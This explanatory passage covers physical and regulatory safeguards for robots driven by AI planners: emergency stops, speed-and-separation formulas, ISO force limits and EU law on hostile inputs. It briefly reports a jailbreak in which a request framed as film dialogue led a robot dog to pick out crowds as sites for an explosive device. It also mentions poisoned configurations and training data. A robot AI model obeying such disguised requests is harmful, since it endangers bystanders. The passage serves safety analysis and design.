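Barez, a co-author of the paper, puts less trust in AI judgement. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) wants safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter. This seems right for a warehouse. But a care robot that helps someone drink has to bring a cup to their face, so it can't have a fixed no-entry zone there. It needs context to judge when its arms may enter the zone, and low limits on speed and force for when it gets that wrong.

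The attacks behind this argument are also quite different from unreadable prompts. In one, researchers got a commercial robot dog to pick out crowds as places for an explosive device by presenting the request as film dialogue. These attacks show that a planner's refusals are fragile, which strengthens the case for checks downstream of the planner. But they leave open how well context-aware checks would work, and there are few numbers on this yet apart from RoboGuard's.

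### Brakes, speed limits and distance

Factories protected people from robots long before robots took instructions in words. An emergency stop cuts or controls the power to the motors when someone presses a button. It's necessary, but slower than automatic limits because a person has to react first. If that takes one second, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s will travel half a metre before the person presses the button.

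Speed and separation monitoring uses scanners to keep the robot away from people while it moves. In simplified form, the distance at which the robot must start to stop is

$$S = v_p\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + B + C,$$

where $v_p$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot, $T_r$ is the system's reaction time, $T_s$ the robot's stopping time, $B$ its braking distance and $C$ an allowance for measurement errors and reach. Engineers usually assume that a person approaches at 1.6 m/s. If the robot moves at 0.5 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes evenly over 0.3 seconds, then $B$ is 0.075 m and

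$$S = 0.64 + 0.05 + 0.075 + C \approx 0.77 \text{ m} + C.$$

An attacker's prompt appears nowhere in this sum.

Where people and robots have to touch, the robot can limit its force. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, gives limits for sustained force of 140 newtons on a hand and 65 newtons on the face. A stiff arm pushing with 200 newtons would exceed both. A properly set force limit would stop the arm before it pushed that hard, but a blade or a hot pan can still injure someone at low force.

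These functions usually run on a separate safety controller. A common requirement for industrial robots, called performance level d, allows less than one dangerous hardware failure per million hours. Nobody can give a comparable figure for a robot model, which is a good reason to keep safety functions out of the model. The separation fails if the computer that runs the model can also change the speed limit, because an attacker who takes over that computer can then change it too. Cutting the power is only a safe response if the machine stays in place without it, whereas a walking humanoid may fall on someone.

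### Standards and EU law

Current rules address tampering more directly than Barez suggests when he calls the laws of the UK, US and EU completely unprepared. The EU texts explicitly mention hostile interference, and one mentions hostile inputs. But they were written with hacked machines and altered software in mind, and it's less clear what they require of a company whose robot misreads a typo.

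**ISO 10218:2025**, the international safety standard for industrial robots, came out in February 2025 in two parts, one for the robot and one for the finished installation. It includes the older guidance on contact with people and adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety, but it has no test for hostile prompts. It's voluntary, though manufacturers commonly use it to show that they comply with the law.

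**The EU Machinery Regulation** (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. It requires control systems to withstand, where the risks call for it, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must also record evidence of interventions in its software and changes to its configuration, so a poisoned configuration file would leave a trace. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. It is debatable whether a model with frozen weights is "self-evolving". Even if it is, putting a bowl on the wrong plate may be within the task as the manufacturer defined it.

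**The Cyber Resilience Act** (2024/2847) covers products with digital elements, including robots. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The main requirements, which apply from 11 December 2027, include protecting commands, programs and configuration against changes the user hasn't authorised. This clearly covers an intruder who edits the task queue. It applies less clearly when the user pastes in a string from a shared file, because the user has authorised the change without understanding it.

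**The AI Act** (2024/1689) comes closest to the subject. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model err, which include unreadable prompts. But it applies only to high-risk systems, which for machinery mainly means AI that serves as a safety component and needs assessment by an outside body. It may not cover a robot model that only does the work while a certified controller keeps people safe. Under the 2024 text, the high-risk rules were to apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as August 2028. Manufacturers therefore need to check the latest amended version for the date and for how the act interacts with machinery law.

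Barez makes a stronger case about blame. If a robot injures someone after a bad prompt, the fault could lie with the person who gave the command, the maker of the robot or the developer of the model, and he notes that nobody has tested existing liability law on such a case. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, which should make it easier to claim against a manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so a research group that publishes a model's weights for free may not be liable, while the company that builds them into a robot would be.
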